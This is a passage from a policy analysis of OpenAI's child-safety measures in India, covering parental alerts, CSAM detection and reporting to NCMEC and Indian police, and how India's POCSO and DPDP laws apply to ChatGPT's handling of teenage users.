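Critics object that optional controls leave the work to parents, who have to hear about them, open an account, persuade a teenager to link accounts and find the right menu. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that the settings can be tricky to find for anyone new to ChatGPT, and that many of the teen mode's most important features depend on linking. Richer and better-educated parents tend to manage these steps more easily, so the controls may mostly protect children who already have the most help.

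OpenAI applies protections by default, whether or not a teen's account is linked to a parent's. This works well for replies but not for alerts, because OpenAI cannot warn a parent whose phone number it does not have. OpenAI could reduce this problem by asking every new user under 18 to optionally name an adult as an emergency contact. This would take a minute, and the adult would not need an account.

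In a home with one phone, children may use their mother's account. With no separate teen account to link to hers, OpenAI can't send her a parental alert. If she has set up Trusted Contact for herself and her daughter writes about suicide on her account, OpenAI might send a warning to the mother's sister, who would think the mother was in danger. A phone call between the sisters might clear this up, but it might also leave the daughter's distress unnoticed.

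If the mother and daughter have separate accounts on the same phone, the alert may appear while the daughter is holding the phone. She could delete it before her mother sees it, or her brother could read it first. The family would do better to have alerts sent by text to another phone, if there is one.

### When the danger is at home

A self-harm alert depends on the parent to help. Some teenagers are in distress because a parent hits them, or would throw them out for being gay. Tech Edition (2025) pointed out at the launch that OpenAI had not explained what it would do when a parent is the source of the risk.

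The design gives teenagers some protection. The teenager has to accept the link, can end it and can choose which parent to invite. The alert gives the type of concern but no details, so a father would learn that his son may be thinking of self-harm but not that the boy had written about him. Reviewers might hold back an alert if the conversation mentions abuse, but OpenAI has published no rule requiring them to.

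Consent to linking accounts means less when the parent controls the phone. A girl who has to ask a parent every time she goes online can hardly refuse that parent's invitation to link, and if she unlinks later, the parent gets a notice. Even an alert with little detail can do harm, because a frightened or angry parent may demand to know what she wrote, and on a shared phone the parent can open her account and look.

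Fear of being found out may also stop teenagers from writing anything. South First describes a study of 20 students in Karnataka, aged 18 to 25, who had used chatbots for mental health support. One liked getting counselling without anyone finding out, because their parents would overreact. These students were adults and the sample is tiny, but a 15-year-old could easily feel the same.

These problems are a reason to let teenagers choose who receives the alerts, but not to abolish them, since many parents would help and some teenagers would otherwise tell no one. OpenAI already lets adults pick any trusted adult as their contact. A girl in a crowded home might choose an aunt in another town, who has her own phone and could call Tele-MANAS with her. OpenAI would have to guard against teenagers naming an older boyfriend or a friend posing as an adult, and some parents would resent being left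 out. But for a teenager who is afraid of her parents, an alert to someone she chose would still be much safer than one to them.

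## Preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images of children

OpenAI's measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) apply to every account, whatever the user's age. They don't require age prediction, linked accounts or a second phone in the family, so they suit Indian homes better than most of the Blueprint's other protections.

People can use AI to make child sexual abuse material by altering a photo of a real child or by generating an image of a child who doesn't exist. An altered photo can humiliate the child in it even if nobody physically abused them. Police may also waste days trying to identify the child in a generated image because they don't know the child isn't real.

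### How a company tries to prevent it

Before training a model, a company can search the training data for CSAM and remove it. This makes the model less able to produce such images but not incapable, so the company still needs other safeguards. In 2025 such searches led Amazon's AI division to send more than 1.1 million reports of possible CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects companies' reports and passes them to police worldwide. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the reports from Amazon's AI division contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

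Once people are using the model, it can refuse requests for sexual abuse images of children, and separate classifiers can check both the request and the result. This is the only step that stops an image from being made. It works less well when a request is ambiguous.

A company can check uploads by comparing them with fingerprints of known images, called hashes. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to their list, and by the end of 2025 they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Matching is useful because the same images circulate for years. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. But a newly generated image has no hash on any list.

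To catch images that nobody has reported before, companies use classifiers that estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Classifiers make mistakes, especially when a person's age is hard to judge. They might flag a photo that a mother uploads to ask about her baby's rash. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless images, it would flag 10,000 of every 100 million, so a person should check the result before anyone calls the police. OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material on 16 November 2026, along with guidance for developers and support for investigators, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

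When a company finds CSAM, it can close the account, and US law requires it to report the material to NCMEC. The user may then move to another service. To make this harder, companies share warning signals through a programme called Lantern. They shared 5,000 AI-related signals in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2024, according to *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* by the Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs Lantern.

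OpenAI's safeguards do not affect what people do with other companies' software. Even perfect safeguards would leave Indian schoolgirls at risk from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. NCMEC is tracking cases in which teenagers use these apps against their classmates.

### OpenAI's reports to NCMEC

OpenAI publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC and how many images, videos and other pieces of content they contain. The table compares figures for the first half of each year. The 2024 figures come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the 2025 figures from a report by OpenAI and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

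| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by another 69% in the second. They include CSAM that users uploaded and requests for CSAM, which can be counted even if ChatGPT refused them, so the figures do not measure how many abusive images ChatGPT made.

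Part of the rise probably comes from having more users. If twice as many people use ChatGPT and the same share of them misuse it, reports will double. Better detection also raises the count, because a new classifier finds material that OpenAI would previously have missed. More people may also be trying to misuse AI this way. The totals alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

OpenAI also seems to have changed how it files reports. The average report contained more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one since then. The number of pieces rose 23-fold between 2024 and 2025, much less than the 79-fold rise in reports. OpenAI can report the same user or image more than once, and its totals include follow-up reports on serious cases. The 2025 figures predate the Sora video app, which OpenAI released that September.

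OpenAI could make the trend much clearer by publishing the number of accounts it reported per million users, and by separating uploads, refused requests and images its models produced. An increase in the last group would be the most worrying, since it would mean the safeguards had failed more often.

NCMEC's figures for the whole industry have similar problems. It received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC first gave a total of 1.5 million, including 1.1 million from Amazon. A later version of its page gives more than 400,000, roughly the total without Amazon's reports. More than 7,000 of these concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons.

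The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts assess the images themselves, provides better evidence of a real rise. Its analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). An increase this large in half the time is hard to explain by more searching alone. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the analysts recorded age and sex.

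### Whether OpenAI's work is "industry-leading"

In the Blueprint, OpenAI calls its work against CSAM "industry-leading." Report counts are little help in judging the quality of that work. Meta sent NCMEC more reports than OpenAI did, nearly 11 million in 2025 according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, but Meta runs social networks on which billions of people share pictures. NCMEC has also complained that big technology firms "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions of them lack basic information.

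Report quality is a fairer test, and OpenAI does better on it. NCMEC lists 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to work out where the offence took place in more than half of them. OpenAI is not on the list, but three AI rivals are: Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies (which makes companion chatbots) and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok).

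This is a low bar, however, because a company could omit the location from 49% of its reports and stay off the list. Amazon and xAI had also improved significantly by early 2026, according to NCMEC. Google publishes its number of reports but not the share that involve AI, so outsiders cannot properly compare it with OpenAI.

The published figures show that OpenAI was better than several rivals in one respect. To support OpenAI's larger claim, both it and other companies would need to publish how many of their reports police could act on and how often their safeguards fail in tests.

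### From NCMEC to the Indian police

Suppose a man in Pune uploads CSAM to ChatGPT. OpenAI detects it and sends NCMEC a report with the image and account details. NCMEC works out that the user is probably in India and makes the report available to the National Crime Records Bureau, a central government agency. The bureau passes it through the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal to the police in Maharashtra, who have to identify the man and build a case. The Indian government described these last steps in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament.

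If a phone is shared, the account may lead police to a household but not to the person responsible. Police can ask OpenAI for more information, but governments seldom do. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 794 requests for user data worldwide, about crimes of every kind, while it sent NCMEC more than 126,000 reports. Police may not need to ask for more when a report already contains the evidence, but many reports probably lead to no investigation.

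NCMEC linked 1.93 million reports to India in 2025, second only to the United States, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026). India's total was 8.92 million in 2023 and 2.25 million in 2024. The article says individuals filed the 2025 reports, but companies submit more than 99% of NCMEC's reports worldwide.

Reports linked to India fell by three-quarters in a year, but abuse almost certainly didn't fall that much. NCMEC had begun to let companies combine reports about the same viral image, which probably explains much of the drop. Reports linked to Pakistan and Bangladesh also roughly halved in 2024, according to State of Children's *Country-Specific Reports of Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (OCSEA), 2021–2024*.

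Even the lower number is far more than the police can investigate. Indian police recorded 187,702 crimes of all kinds against children in 2024, according to the Tribune's *Nearly 9 in 10 cybercrimes against children involve sexually explicit content* (2026). NCMEC linked 12 times as many reports to India that year. Many were duplicates or lacked useful details, but someone still has to sort them.

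Indian officials think the route through the United States wastes time when a child is in danger. After a BBC investigation found advertisements for CSAM on Instagram, they pressed companies to report directly to India. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised in August 2026, and the company agreed to report directly the following month, according to Business Standard's *Meta agrees to share details of CSAM with Indian law enforcement agencies* (2026). Meta will send reports to the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre's cybercrime portal, according to Singh's *Meta opens direct route to I4C on CSAM* (2026).

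Google announced a similar decision on 21 September, according to The Straits Times' *Google to report child sexual abuse content directly to India's authorities* (2026). Officials had also pressed Microsoft. Coverage of these agreements does not mention OpenAI, whose reports probably still reach India only through NCMEC.

NCMEC's *India's Supreme Court ruling both clarifies and complicates* argues that reporting the same material twice wastes money and staff time and could delay investigations. NCMEC has an interest in remaining the central channel, but the concern is reasonable, since Indian police would have to match the two sets of reports. Direct reporting seems most useful for emergencies. In 2025 NCMEC treated about 53,000 of its 21.3 million reports as urgent, or about one in 400. OpenAI could send cases like these directly to India and leave the rest to NCMEC.

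### Indian law and wholly AI-made images

Section 67B of the Information Technology Act makes it a crime to publish, create, download, browse or share electronic material, including text and images, that shows children in a sexually explicit way. A first conviction carries up to five years in prison.

A definition in the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences (POCSO) Act, 2012, deals with AI more directly. Since 2019 it has included computer-generated images "indistinguishable from an actual child" and images created, adapted or modified so that they appear to depict a child. NCMEC's *India*, a summary of Indian law, treats the definition as covering computer-generated material.

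A realistic picture made entirely by AI therefore seems to be illegal in India, even if no real child was involved. A nude picture of a classmate made from her school photo also seems to be illegal if it shows sexually explicit conduct, a term the Act does not define. The law is less certain for drawings and cartoons, which nobody would mistake for an actual child, because a court would have to decide whether they "appear to depict a child".

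In September 2024, the Supreme Court overturned a Madras High Court ruling that "mere possession" of CSAM was not an offence under the POCSO Act (*Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish*). The Act still links possession to an intention, such as sharing the material, but a court can infer that intention from a failure to delete or report the material. The case was about downloaded videos, so the court did not have to rule on a wholly AI-made image.

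The court also held that social media companies must report these offences to the Indian police as well as to NCMEC. Section 19 of the POCSO Act requires any person to report, so it may well cover a chatbot company too. NCMEC pointed out that some lawyers think US law allows companies to send such reports only to NCMEC, in which case they could not obey both countries' laws. Meta and Google have evidently found a way to report directly, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it can't.

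In February 2026, the same month as the Blueprint, India amended its rules for online intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host other people's content. These companies now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. They have two hours if someone complains about a nude or altered intimate image of themselves. Lawful AI-generated content must carry a label and traceable metadata, while AI-generated child sexual abuse material is banned even if labelled. Companies that break the rules can lose their protection from liability for users' content, according to the CADE Project's *India strengthens online safety rules with stricter requirements*.

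These rules fit Instagram better than ChatGPT. A girl can complain about a fake picture that someone posts, but she won't know about one that a classmate makes and keeps in a private chat. It is also debatable whether ChatGPT is an intermediary when it writes a reply or makes an image itself.

### Evidence from India

Good figures on AI-made sexual images of Indian minors do not exist. The closest evidence comes from the RATI Foundation's helpline, where about 10% of cases involve images manipulated with AI, often for blackmail or public shaming. StopVAW's *India* (2025) takes this figure from *Make it Real*, a report that RATI wrote with Tattle, an Indian group that works on online harm. The figure includes adults, and the published summary concentrates on women, so it isn't a rate for teenagers.

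RATI also runs Meri Trustline with the IWF for children whose own sexual images are online. A child can contact a counsellor by phone, WhatsApp or email and receive a secure link for sending the images to the IWF's analysts. According to the IWF's *Meri Trustline*, the IWF received 184 reports this way in 2025 and judged 86 criminal under British law, up from 10 the year before. All 86 showed girls aged 16 or 17.

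The IWF doesn't publish how many of these images involved AI, and 86 reports are too few to estimate how common the problem is in a country of India's size. The increase may only mean that more girls have heard of the service. Many others will never report, since girls who contacted the IWF often feared that family or friends would find out.

An Indian teenager may need help reporting such an image and getting it removed. Counsellors at the service sometimes file the report themselves because a child cannot manage the online form. NCMEC's free Take It Down service, which creates a fingerprint of an intimate image so that participating platforms can find and remove it, had more visitors from India in 2025 than from any country except the United States. ChatGPT could recommend both services when a teenager writes that someone has made a fake nude of her.

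The courts are a much slower remedy. According to Business Standard, police registered 2,511 cases in 2024 of publishing or transmitting sexually explicit material showing women, and more than 94% of such cases remain pending. These figures give some idea of how long a prosecution can take, though they do not cover children, whose cases go to special courts.

### OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint of April 2026

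OpenAI published its main proposals on child sexual abuse material two months after the Indian Blueprint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) dates them to 8 April. The full paper, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), is about American law and had input from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and two state attorneys general.

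OpenAI wants every US state to explicitly ban AI-generated and digitally altered child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By August 2025, 45 had done so. It also wants states to punish attempts to create CSAM, so that police can act against someone who repeatedly asks an AI for it, even if the AI refuses each time. India needs these changes less because its POCSO Act already covers computer-generated images and attempts to commit the Act's offences.

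The paper also proposes legal protection for companies that search for CSAM or test their own safeguards in good faith. A tester who finds that a model will generate CSAM may have created illegal material in the process. The proposed protection would also benefit OpenAI, but would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. In India, the POCSO Act allows people to keep material to report it or use it as evidence, but it has no obvious exception for testing AI.

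The blueprint's most useful advice for India concerns the quality of companies' reports of abuse material. OpenAI recommends that companies state who was involved, what they did, where and when, and whether the material appears to be AI-made. It also says people should review the most serious cases, and companies should combine reports about one user or incident instead of filing one for each image.

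OpenAI may not yet follow that last piece of advice consistently, since its reports still averaged about one piece of content each in the first half of 2026. The advice on location is too general for India. OpenAI gives "U.S. vs non-U.S." as an example of what to include, but a report about an Indian user needs to identify the state, and preferably the city, to reach the right police force.

Attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah welcomed the paper but wrote that any voluntary framework depends on "the specificity of its commitments". In India, OpenAI could specifically commit to reporting urgent cases directly to the cybercrime portal, as Meta and Google have agreed to do, and to publishing how many Indian cases it reports each year.

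## What Indian law requires for users under 18

India's criminal law on child sexual abuse material is already in force, but companies do not have to comply with the country's main rules on children's personal data until 13 May 2027. Those rules come from the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (the DPDP Act). OpenAI therefore did not break them in 2026 by letting 14-year-olds in India open ChatGPT accounts on their own, but it will need an exemption to keep doing so once the rules apply.

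The Act applies to OpenAI even if the company processes Indian users' data in the United States. It covers processing abroad that is connected with offering goods or services to people in India.

### Section 9 of the DPDP Act

The DPDP Act defines a child as anyone under 18. In the European Union the cutoff is between 13 and 16, according to *Processing of childrens personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025) by the Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice. The firm points out in *Verifiable consent for processing personal data of children under the DPDP Act* (2026) that India's rules for children therefore cover many teenagers whom other countries treat as independent users.

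Section 9 sets out what a company must do if it decides why and how to process a child's data, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT:

- It must obtain verifiable consent from a parent or lawful guardian before it processes any of the child's personal data.
- It must not process the data in a way that is likely to harm the child's well-being.
- It must not carry out "tracking or behavioural monitoring of children" or direct targeted advertising at them.

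"Processing" includes collecting, storing and using data, so OpenAI processes a teenager's data both when it opens an account and when ChatGPT answers a message. A parent's consent satisfies only the first duty. A parent cannot authorise a company to monitor a child's behaviour, because the ban on monitoring has no exception for consent.

The government can exempt certain types of company or purposes from the consent requirement and the ban on monitoring and targeted advertising. It cannot use this power to lift the ban on harmful processing. If a 15-year-old told ChatGPT about her weight and it used that information to write her a crash diet, OpenAI might breach the Act even if her parents had agreed to the account. But the Act does not define a harmful effect on well-being, and it is unclear how far the ban covers a chatbot's replies.

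Section 9 also lets the government exempt an individual company from some or all of the consent and monitoring rules for children above an age the government chooses, if it is satisfied that the company processes children's data in a "verifiably safe" way. OpenAI could ask for an age of 13, which would let it keep its present minimum. It would need much better evidence than the Blueprint, which has no targets or outside audit. The independent evidence also includes the Youth AI Safety Institute's rating of ChatGPT as an "unacceptable risk" for minors.

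The maximum penalty for breaching section 9 is 200 crore rupees (roughly $20 million). The Data Protection Board, the new regulator, can impose it only for a significant breach. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company gained from it, and what the company did to limit the damage. OpenAI's safeguards could therefore reduce a penalty even if they did not excuse the breach.

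For a company of OpenAI's size, losing access to India would be worse than the fine. Once the Board has penalised a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block the company's service in the public interest. The government must give the company a hearing before deciding.

### The start date and the empty Board

The government is bringing the Act into force in three stages. The provisions that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. A year later, companies could begin applying to become consent managers. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as licensed services for giving, tracking and withdrawing consent across many apps. The duties to children and the penalties start in the third stage.

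In mid-November 2026, the IT ministry again gave the date for that stage as 13 May 2027, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, gives 12 May in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Processing of Personal Data of Children*. The dates differ because there are two ways to count 18 months, and the extra day makes little practical difference to a company that has to rebuild its sign-up process.

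The government also issued an order in 2026 clarifying the consent requirements for children, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Such an order can fill gaps in the Act but cannot contradict it, so it cannot lower the general age from 18 or abolish parental consent.

The Board still had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The IT ministry had invited applications on 6 May for a chairperson and four members. LiveLaw's *Compliance Without Court* warns that the Board's first orders on matters such as age checks could come after the deadline. Companies would then have to redesign their products without knowing how the Board interprets the law.

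A parent with a complaint must first take it to the company, and can go to the Board only if that fails. A successful complaint might change how OpenAI treats teenagers, but any penalty goes to the government, not the family. The Act also removes a section of the Information Technology Act under which people can claim compensation when a company's poor security exposes sensitive data.

### How a company checks a parent

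The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) set out the details of parental consent. The ministry issued the rules in November 2025, after receiving 6,915 comments and suggestions, according to PIB, the government's press office. The Blueprint appeared three months later, so OpenAI could have used it to explain how ChatGPT would comply.

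Suppose a 15-year-old girl tries to open an account and gives her real age. Under rule 10, the company would have to take these steps:

1. It asks her to name a parent and gives the parent a way to identify herself on the website or app.
2. If the mother already has an account, the company checks whether it holds reliable details of her identity and age.
3. If she has no account, it checks details issued by the government or another authorised body. She can supply them herself or use a digital token that stands for them, for example through a digital locker, an online store for official documents.
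4. Once it has confirmed that she is an identifiable adult and she has consented, the company can create the girl's account.

The process is much the same if the mother opens the account for her daughter.

The Rules require the company to check that the person claiming to be a parent is an adult, but do not clearly require proof that this person is the child's parent. A 19-year-old brother could claim to be a parent and pass the age check. Requiring a birth certificate would make that harder, but would also exclude more families and give companies more sensitive documents. The ministry seems to have chosen a lighter check. This is reasonable for a homework app, but it gives less protection against an older boyfriend who poses as a father.

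The request for consent must be in plain language, and the parent must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, such as Kannada. If a dispute arises, the company has to prove that it gave proper notice and obtained consent.

### ChatGPT compared with the consent rules

ChatGPT already meets the ban on targeted advertising. On consent, it is far from what the Act will require.

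| Subject | The Act and Rules from May 2027 | ChatGPT in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | A parent must consent until the user is 18 | A teenager can sign up alone from 13 |
| The parent's role | The company checks that the parent is an adult before it creates the account | Linking to a parent's account is optional and happens after the teenager has an account |
| Ending consent | The company must stop processing the data within a reasonable time | The teenager's account keeps working after the accounts are unlinked |
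| Training on conversations | Consent must be specific and involve a clear action | On by default for linked teenagers |
| Advertising | No targeted advertising at children | No advertisements on teenagers' accounts |

OpenAI already has most of what it needs to comply. It can link a parent's account to a teenager's, and it uses the company Persona to check adults' ages. It could require both steps before a new Indian account becomes active. The harder problem is commercial, because many teenagers would give up when asked to fetch a parent, and some would enter an earlier year of birth.

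OpenAI would probably also need parental consent for teenagers who already use ChatGPT. The Act lets a company keep processing data under consent that a user gave before the law took effect, as long as it sends a notice. But these teenagers would have given that consent themselves, and section 9 requires a parent's. OpenAI would also receive new personal data each time a teenager wrote to ChatGPT.

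Using conversations for model training by default may be a problem even after a parent agrees to the account. Under the Act, consent covers only the data necessary for a stated purpose. In one of the Act's examples, a medical app asks for a patient's contact list. Even if the patient agrees, the consent does not cover the list, because the app can provide care without it. ChatGPT can likewise help with algebra without using the conversation to train a later model. OpenAI could ask parents about training separately, but a setting that is already on does not look like the "clear affirmative action" the Act requires.

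The Act may also give parents more access to a teenager's data than OpenAI wants them to have. The holder of a child's data rights "includes the parents", so a father could ask OpenAI for a summary of the data it processes about his daughter, or ask it to erase that data. The summary would not be a transcript, and it would reveal little if it listed only categories, such as account details and conversations. But a summary that mentioned questions about contraception could put some girls in danger, and OpenAI has promised teenagers that linking accounts does not let parents read their chats.

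Another rule seems to conflict with OpenAI's efforts to keep less data. It requires companies to keep personal data and records of processing for at least a year, even if the user deletes the account, but Persona deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days. OpenAI might argue that it only needs to keep the result of the check, but the rule has no obvious exception for the documents. Keeping the documents longer would increase the damage from a leak and make parents more reluctant to upload an Aadhaar card.

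### Whether age prediction is behavioural monitoring

Age prediction relies partly on users' habits and the topics they discuss. This is behavioural monitoring in the ordinary sense, and some of the users monitored are necessarily children. Whether it is legal in India depends largely on two exemptions in the Rules, which lift both the consent requirement and the ban on monitoring.

The first exemption covers processing by a company to confirm that a user is not a child. The other covers processing to keep children away from information, services or advertisements likely to harm their well-being. In both cases, the company may process only as much data as the purpose requires.

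There is a good argument that these exemptions permit age prediction. A company cannot tell that a user is an adult without processing data about someone who may be a child, so the ministry must have expected companies to process some children's data. The text does not limit companies to checking documents. Age prediction also helps ChatGPT withhold graphic content from teenagers who lied about their age, which is close to the stated purpose of the other exemption. If every user had to show an identity card instead, OpenAI would collect more sensitive data from hundreds of millions of adults.

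The counterargument is that estimating a user's age does not confirm it. OpenAI's model reportedly classified about 12% of minors as adults at times, which makes it a poor way to confirm age. Watching someone's habits for weeks may also be more than the purpose requires when a digital token could prove the user's age once. This objection is stronger in India than in many countries because the government already supports such tokens. The exemptions would mean little if a company could justify monitoring every child continuously by calling it a safety measure.

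Both arguments are stronger when a user claims to be 25 but writes like a schoolchild, because OpenAI then has a reason to check and the exemptions probably cover a limited analysis. They are weaker as a basis for monitoring a user who has already said she is 15. ChatGPT also estimates when the holder of a teen account has turned 18, although in most cases it could calculate this from the date of birth.

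OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by using age prediction in India only on accounts with a stated adult age, and by offering a token check early. It could also keep the age-prediction signals separate from data it uses for advertising or personalisation, because the exemptions would not cover using those signals for another purpose, such as working out which products a 16-year-old might like.

Even if age prediction is legal, an estimate that a user is under 18 gives OpenAI good reason to think it is processing a child's data without a parent's consent. OpenAI currently moves the user to the under-18 experience and keeps the account active. Under the Act, stricter replies do not replace parental consent, so OpenAI would probably have to pause the account until a parent agreed or the user proved that they were an adult. The Act also has no explicit defence for a company that did not know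 a user was a child, though the Board could consider an honest mistake when setting a penalty.

This makes false alarms more serious. In most countries, an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses some features. In India, a 24-year-old preparing for the civil service exam might lose access to his whole account until he showed an identity document. OpenAI would then have a reason to flag fewer accounts, which would leave more teenagers with adult settings.

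Self-harm alerts are also a form of monitoring. An Indian parent who links accounts agrees to them, but parental consent does not lift section 9's ban on monitoring children. The exemption for keeping harmful material from children fits an alert to a parent less well than it fits software that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. The Act also allows companies to process data without consent to respond to a life-threatening medical emergency, but it does not state whether this permission overrides section 9.

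The Board would probably not apply the law in a way that stops a company from warning a parent about a suicidal child, since the law is meant to protect children. The ministry could remove the doubt by adding an exemption for alerts about serious danger, with a limit on how long companies may keep the messages.

### Families who cannot easily give consent

Parental consent works best when a parent understands the service, has identity documents to hand and can complete an online form, but many Indian teenagers do not have such a parent. Gaur (2026) argues in *Protecting children in the digital age* that the consent rules assume more digital awareness and supervision than many households have. He adds that parents often do not know how platforms use data and approve requests mechanically.

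A parent who cannot complete the consent form keeps their child off ChatGPT, while one who taps "agree" without reading it gives the child access with little protection. A simpler form would help the first parent but might lead more parents to approve carelessly. A short video in the parent's language, followed by one question about what the app does, could help with both problems.

A lack of documents is probably a smaller obstacle than a lack of skills, since most Indian adults have an Aadhaar card. But a parent may work in another city, have a card with the wrong date of birth or be unwilling to upload it to an American company. Teenagers who live with grandparents may have no lawful guardian at home to consent.

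The burden is likely to fall more heavily on girls, who often have less freedom to use a phone. A family that already doubts whether a daughter should use the internet now also has to approve the service, though it may approve it for her brother without discussion.

A teenager who is too afraid of her parents to ask for their consent would lose a place to ask about problems at home, as well as help with homework. The Rules exempt doctors and mental health establishments from the consent requirement when they process a child's data to protect her health, but they do not exempt general chatbots. A girl whose father hits her could speak to a psychologist without him consenting to the use of her data, but she could not lawfully have her own ChatGPT account without a parent's or guardian's agreement. Trained help is usually better for her, though she may find it easier to type her first question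 to a chatbot at night.

There are also good reasons for the rule. A 13-year-old can't judge what a company might do with years of private conversations, and someone should be able to refuse on the child's behalf. Exempting poor families because the parents have less experience online would remove this protection from the children who have the least help. Digital lockers can also make the check easier, since a parent who has set one up doesn't have to find and photograph an ID card for every app.

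That case is stronger for a service that relies on children's data than for one that a pupil mainly uses to study. It also depends on teenagers using their own accounts. If consent is difficult to get, many will use a parent's account or claim to be 18, and either choice may give them adult settings. In a home with one phone, a teenager may find it easiest to fake consent by opening the mother's digital locker with a PIN that the whole family knows.

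The ministry already lets children open an account used only for email without parental consent. It could create a similar exemption for a limited study mode that keeps no memory, shows no advertisements and does not use conversations for training. Teenagers could then get help with chemistry while their parents decided whether to allow the full version.

Schools may offer another route, because the Rules exempt educational institutions when they monitor pupils for educational activities or for their safety. A school that provided an AI tutor might be able to rely on this exemption, with the AI company processing data on the school's behalf. The exemption would not cover a teenager using the ordinary ChatGPT app at home, because OpenAI is not an educational institution.

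### Other Indian rules and proposals

India has no AI law that sets a minimum age for chatbots. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, are not binding and rely mainly on existing laws, including the DPDP Act. OpenAI can therefore follow the guidelines and still break the DPDP Act's consent rules.

The February 2026 changes to India's rules for online intermediaries apply to AI more directly. They cover services that let users create or alter synthetic content, and these services must warn users that unlawful content can lead to punishment, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. This strengthens the argument that ChatGPT's image tool falls under the rules. But the changes deal with content made by users of any age and do not regulate how a chatbot talks to minors.

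Most of the pending proposals on children online concern social media. Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh announced restrictions in March 2026. Members of parliament have proposed bills, and the Supreme Court has a case on minors and social media. The national child rights commission has drafted guidelines, and the IT ministry has delayed a consultation paper.

Whether any of these proposals would affect ChatGPT depends mainly on how the final text defines social media. India's existing rules define a social media intermediary as one that primarily or solely enables interaction between two or more users. ChatGPT mostly connects one user with a model, so a law with that definition would probably leave it out. WhatsApp connects people and might be covered, along with the Meta AI assistant inside it. In Maharashtra, more children learn with Meta AI than with ChatGPT, so a restriction on social media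 could lead some of them to switch from Meta AI to another chatbot.

The proposals also differ in how likely they are to become binding. State restrictions may face a court challenge because India's constitution gives the central government power over communications. Private members' bills, which come from MPs who are not ministers, hardly ever pass; the last one became law in 1970. The child rights commission can only recommend rules. A Supreme Court ruling would carry more weight, though one about social media companies would not automatically apply to chatbots.

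The IT ministry's consultation paper could address chatbots most directly, since a consultation comes before any final wording. The ministry could ask whether a chatbot that remembers a teenager and talks like a friend needs separate rules. The DPDP Act covers what a company does with the teenager's data, but it was not written to regulate when a chatbot should recommend a helpline or stop sounding affectionate. Indian families still depend mostly on OpenAI's own rules for those matters.

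## What OpenAI did in India after the release

### Children at the India AI Impact Summit

The India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, and Sam Altman was among the company heads who attended. On 19 February, the prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for more vigilance about children's safety in a speech published on his official website, PMINDIA. He said AI must be "child-safe and family-guided", just as schools choose a syllabus with care. Modi did not mention OpenAI or the Blueprint, but his remark fits the Blueprint's picture of parents and teachers closely involved in what teenagers do online.

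French President Emmanuel Macron wanted firmer action and urged Modi to join France, which was preparing to ban social networks for children under 15, according to Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media*. India was already discussing age-based restrictions with social media companies. Macron also said that protecting children from AI would be a priority for the G7 group of rich democracies, DW reported. The ban he proposed would cover social media but not chatbots, which suits OpenAI.

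Altman talked about how quickly AI was developing. The Irish Examiner's *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’* reported in the same passage that Adam Raine's family was suing OpenAI.

The summit's declaration covers access to computing, security, science, skills and energy use, but does not mention children. The initiatives it lists are voluntary. The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), names 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency as endorsers.

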